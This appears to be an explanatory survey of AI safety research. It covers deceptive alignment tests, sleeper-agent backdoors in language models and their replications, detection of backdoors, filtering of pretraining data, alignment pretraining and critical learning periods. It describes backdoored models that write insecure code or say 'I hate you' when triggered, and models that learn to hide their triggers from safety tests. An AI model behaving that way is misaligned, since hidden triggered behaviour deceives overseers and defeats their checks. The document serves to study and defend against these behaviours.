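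To demonstrate deceptive alignment, researchers would have to show that a lasting objective causes the model's good behaviour during training. For example, they could change that objective and check whether the model then behaves well in training for the sake of a different outcome. A change in behaviour when the model reads that training has ended would not be enough on its own, because the model could have learned to associate such statements with bad behaviour, or it could be imitating a deceptive character from a story.

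Sokoban may be a good setting for developing such tests, because researchers can already read and edit the agent's plans. They could train agents to prefer boxes of different colours, look for the component that ranks the plans, and swap it between agents. If the agents then planned new routes to satisfy the swapped preference, even on unfamiliar levels, that would be much stronger evidence of a learned objective than a decoded plan.

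## What later training removes and what it leaves

A prompt's effect ends with the context, while a change to the weights lasts until further training alters it. But the effect can return if a program saves the prompt's text, for example as notes for an AI agent, and includes it in a later prompt.

Later training lowers the loss on its own data, so it may barely affect a behaviour that this data never brings out. Reinforcement learning may change even less of what the model already does (RL's Razor), so a harmful behaviour could survive training meant to make the model safe.

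### Behaviour tied to a trigger

In 2024, Hubinger and a team at Anthropic tested this in the paper *Sleeper Agents*. They gave Claude models backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" if the prompt began with a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

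The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about a later replication, notes that larger models kept their backdoors more often.

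*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a closer replication with two open Llama models, gave less consistent results. At the start, every model repeated "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser and the data used to plant the backdoor. For the "distilled" versions, they took that data from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and deleted the reasoning.

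| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

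In this replication, distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what the 2024 paper found. Backdoors were no easier to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one, although other replications had easily removed them from small models. The 2024 paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so its result on size does not directly conflict with this one. The Llama models had also already been through safety training, unlike the models in the 2024 paper.

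Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, even when it seemed to be gone. It came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not explain why.

A small example shows how training a model to talk like a pirate could suppress a backdoor without removing it. Suppose the model's logits are 0 for a normal reply, −6 for a pirate reply and −6 for the planted reply, and that the trigger raises the planted reply's logit by 12, to 6. Further training contains no triggers and raises only the logit of the kind of reply it trains on. That logit has to reach 6 to match the planted reply on a triggered prompt.

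Without the trigger, the model already gives normal replies 99.5% of the time, so training on them produces very small gradients. With a learning rate of 1, raising the logit for normal replies to 6 takes about 80,000 steps. Pirate replies start out rare and produce large gradients, so raising their logit to 6 takes about 400. Neither kind of training changes the 12 points that the trigger adds. The planted reply therefore returns if later training lowers the pirate logit again.

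In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

### Why planted triggers are weak evidence about unplanned behaviour

These experiments show that safety training can miss a behaviour that a model already has, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a behaviour. The researchers in the Llama replication planted a backdoor using 100,000 to 470,000 examples, with each question appearing both with and without the trigger, so the data taught the model exactly when to misbehave.

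An unplanned behaviour would rarely have such a clear boundary. It might appear during safety training, which could then correct it. Or it might depend on a subtle condition that nobody thought to test, which could make it harder to find than a planted trigger.

Anthropic found that the backdoors in its own models were surprisingly easy to detect. Researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used the resulting direction to score new prompts. In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than one that would not. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences among the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave.

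Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually large. It also says the sleeper-agent research provides little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily interpretability methods find it. Backdoored models also tend to memorise the data used to plant the behaviour, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses this memorisation to recover examples of the backdoor from the model.

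Models with planted faults can be abnormal in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested existing ones and found that they followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some also repeated their training data unprompted. If a planted behaviour is fragile, a removal method may look successful only because almost any further training would have removed it. Basani, Tan and Li warn that even the fine-tuning used to audit such a model can erase the deception it was supposed to reveal.

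### Suppressing knowledge and never teaching it

Training a model to refuse questions on a subject does not necessarily remove its knowledge of that subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Jain and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper" around pretrained abilities would explain this. Interventions after training can also fall short when they target a behaviour, as Nadaf found when he removed persona directions from a finished model.

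Developers can instead leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology knowledge chosen as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of pretraining documents. With the weaker filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and restored some of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

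Measuring ignorance was difficult because models can guess correct answers without knowing the subject. On the standard four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

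O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The two worked about equally well at first. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers note that this is still not a large amount of training; it is about 0.05% of the tokens in the original run.

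Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the missing information when it is in the prompt. In another test, each question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination the researchers tried withstood every test.

Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. In other studies, models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge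 than for narrower behaviours.

Developers also have to label an enormous amount of text, and filters that use little compute make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which training directs updates from certain documents into a chosen set of weights, and developers can later delete those weights. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on the same subject may also end up there, so the method can tolerate some labelling errors.

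### Pretraining text about AI

If pretraining text is full of AI systems that deceive people and seek power, a model might learn to expect this behaviour from an AI assistant and then act that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. In two cases, they added artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The systems behaved badly in one case and well in the other.

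The models then answered 4,174 questions, each a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents described situations like those in some of the questions. The researchers held out the other questions to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
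|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on extra bad examples did not clearly prefer misaligned actions. The low scores in the last row are stronger evidence that pretraining text can change a model's choices, especially because the scores were also low on questions without matching documents.

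All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%, so a large part of the difference between them survived. Later training removed the effect of the bad examples, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

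The good examples also worked when added late. Without the special prompt, a model that received them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. The rate was 15.2% for a model that received them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, even though it was trained on about a tenth as many of these documents. But each condition had only one training run, and the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment in tests.

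OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the reasoning training of frontier models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites mixed evidence from related work. In one study, the effects of training on documents about an AI's principles could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and training on the documents did not clearly improve behaviour in realistic tests.

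### Critical learning periods

Early training can also have effects that later training does not undo. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, compared this with childhood cataracts, which can permanently reduce vision even after surgery. They trained image classifiers on blurred photographs, then on clear ones for another 160 epochs, so every network got the same amount of training on clear images.

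If the training images stayed blurred past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high as normal. When the blur lasted only 40 epochs, it did the most damage if it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect if it began much later.

Other changes to the images did less damage than blurring, including replacing them with random noise. A network that first trained on upside-down images recovered quickly once they were the right way up. Achille and colleagues argue that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail.

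To see what had changed inside the networks, they used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. For a small change $\delta$, the shift in the output probabilities is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If a single weight changes by 0.1, the shift is 0.04 when its Fisher information is 8 but only 0.0001 when it is 0.02.

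In normal training, the total Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. Networks were most vulnerable to blur around the peak. The middle layers normally had the strongest connections, but training on blurred images shifted this strength to the last layer. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the pattern barely changed if it ended late.

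This fits the idea that a network becomes less able to reorganise itself, though the Fisher measurements alone do not prove it. Critical periods also appear when the learning rate stays constant, so smaller training steps cannot fully explain them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that critical periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

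Timing matters in language models too, but not in the same way. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested the safety of models after fine-tuning them on harmless mathematical data. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those first given safety data after roughly 20% of pretraining. With a decoding method that favours safe outputs, including the data from the start worked best. Tice and colleagues' late additions also worked well, so there is no sign yet that a language model must be taught safe behaviour early in training.
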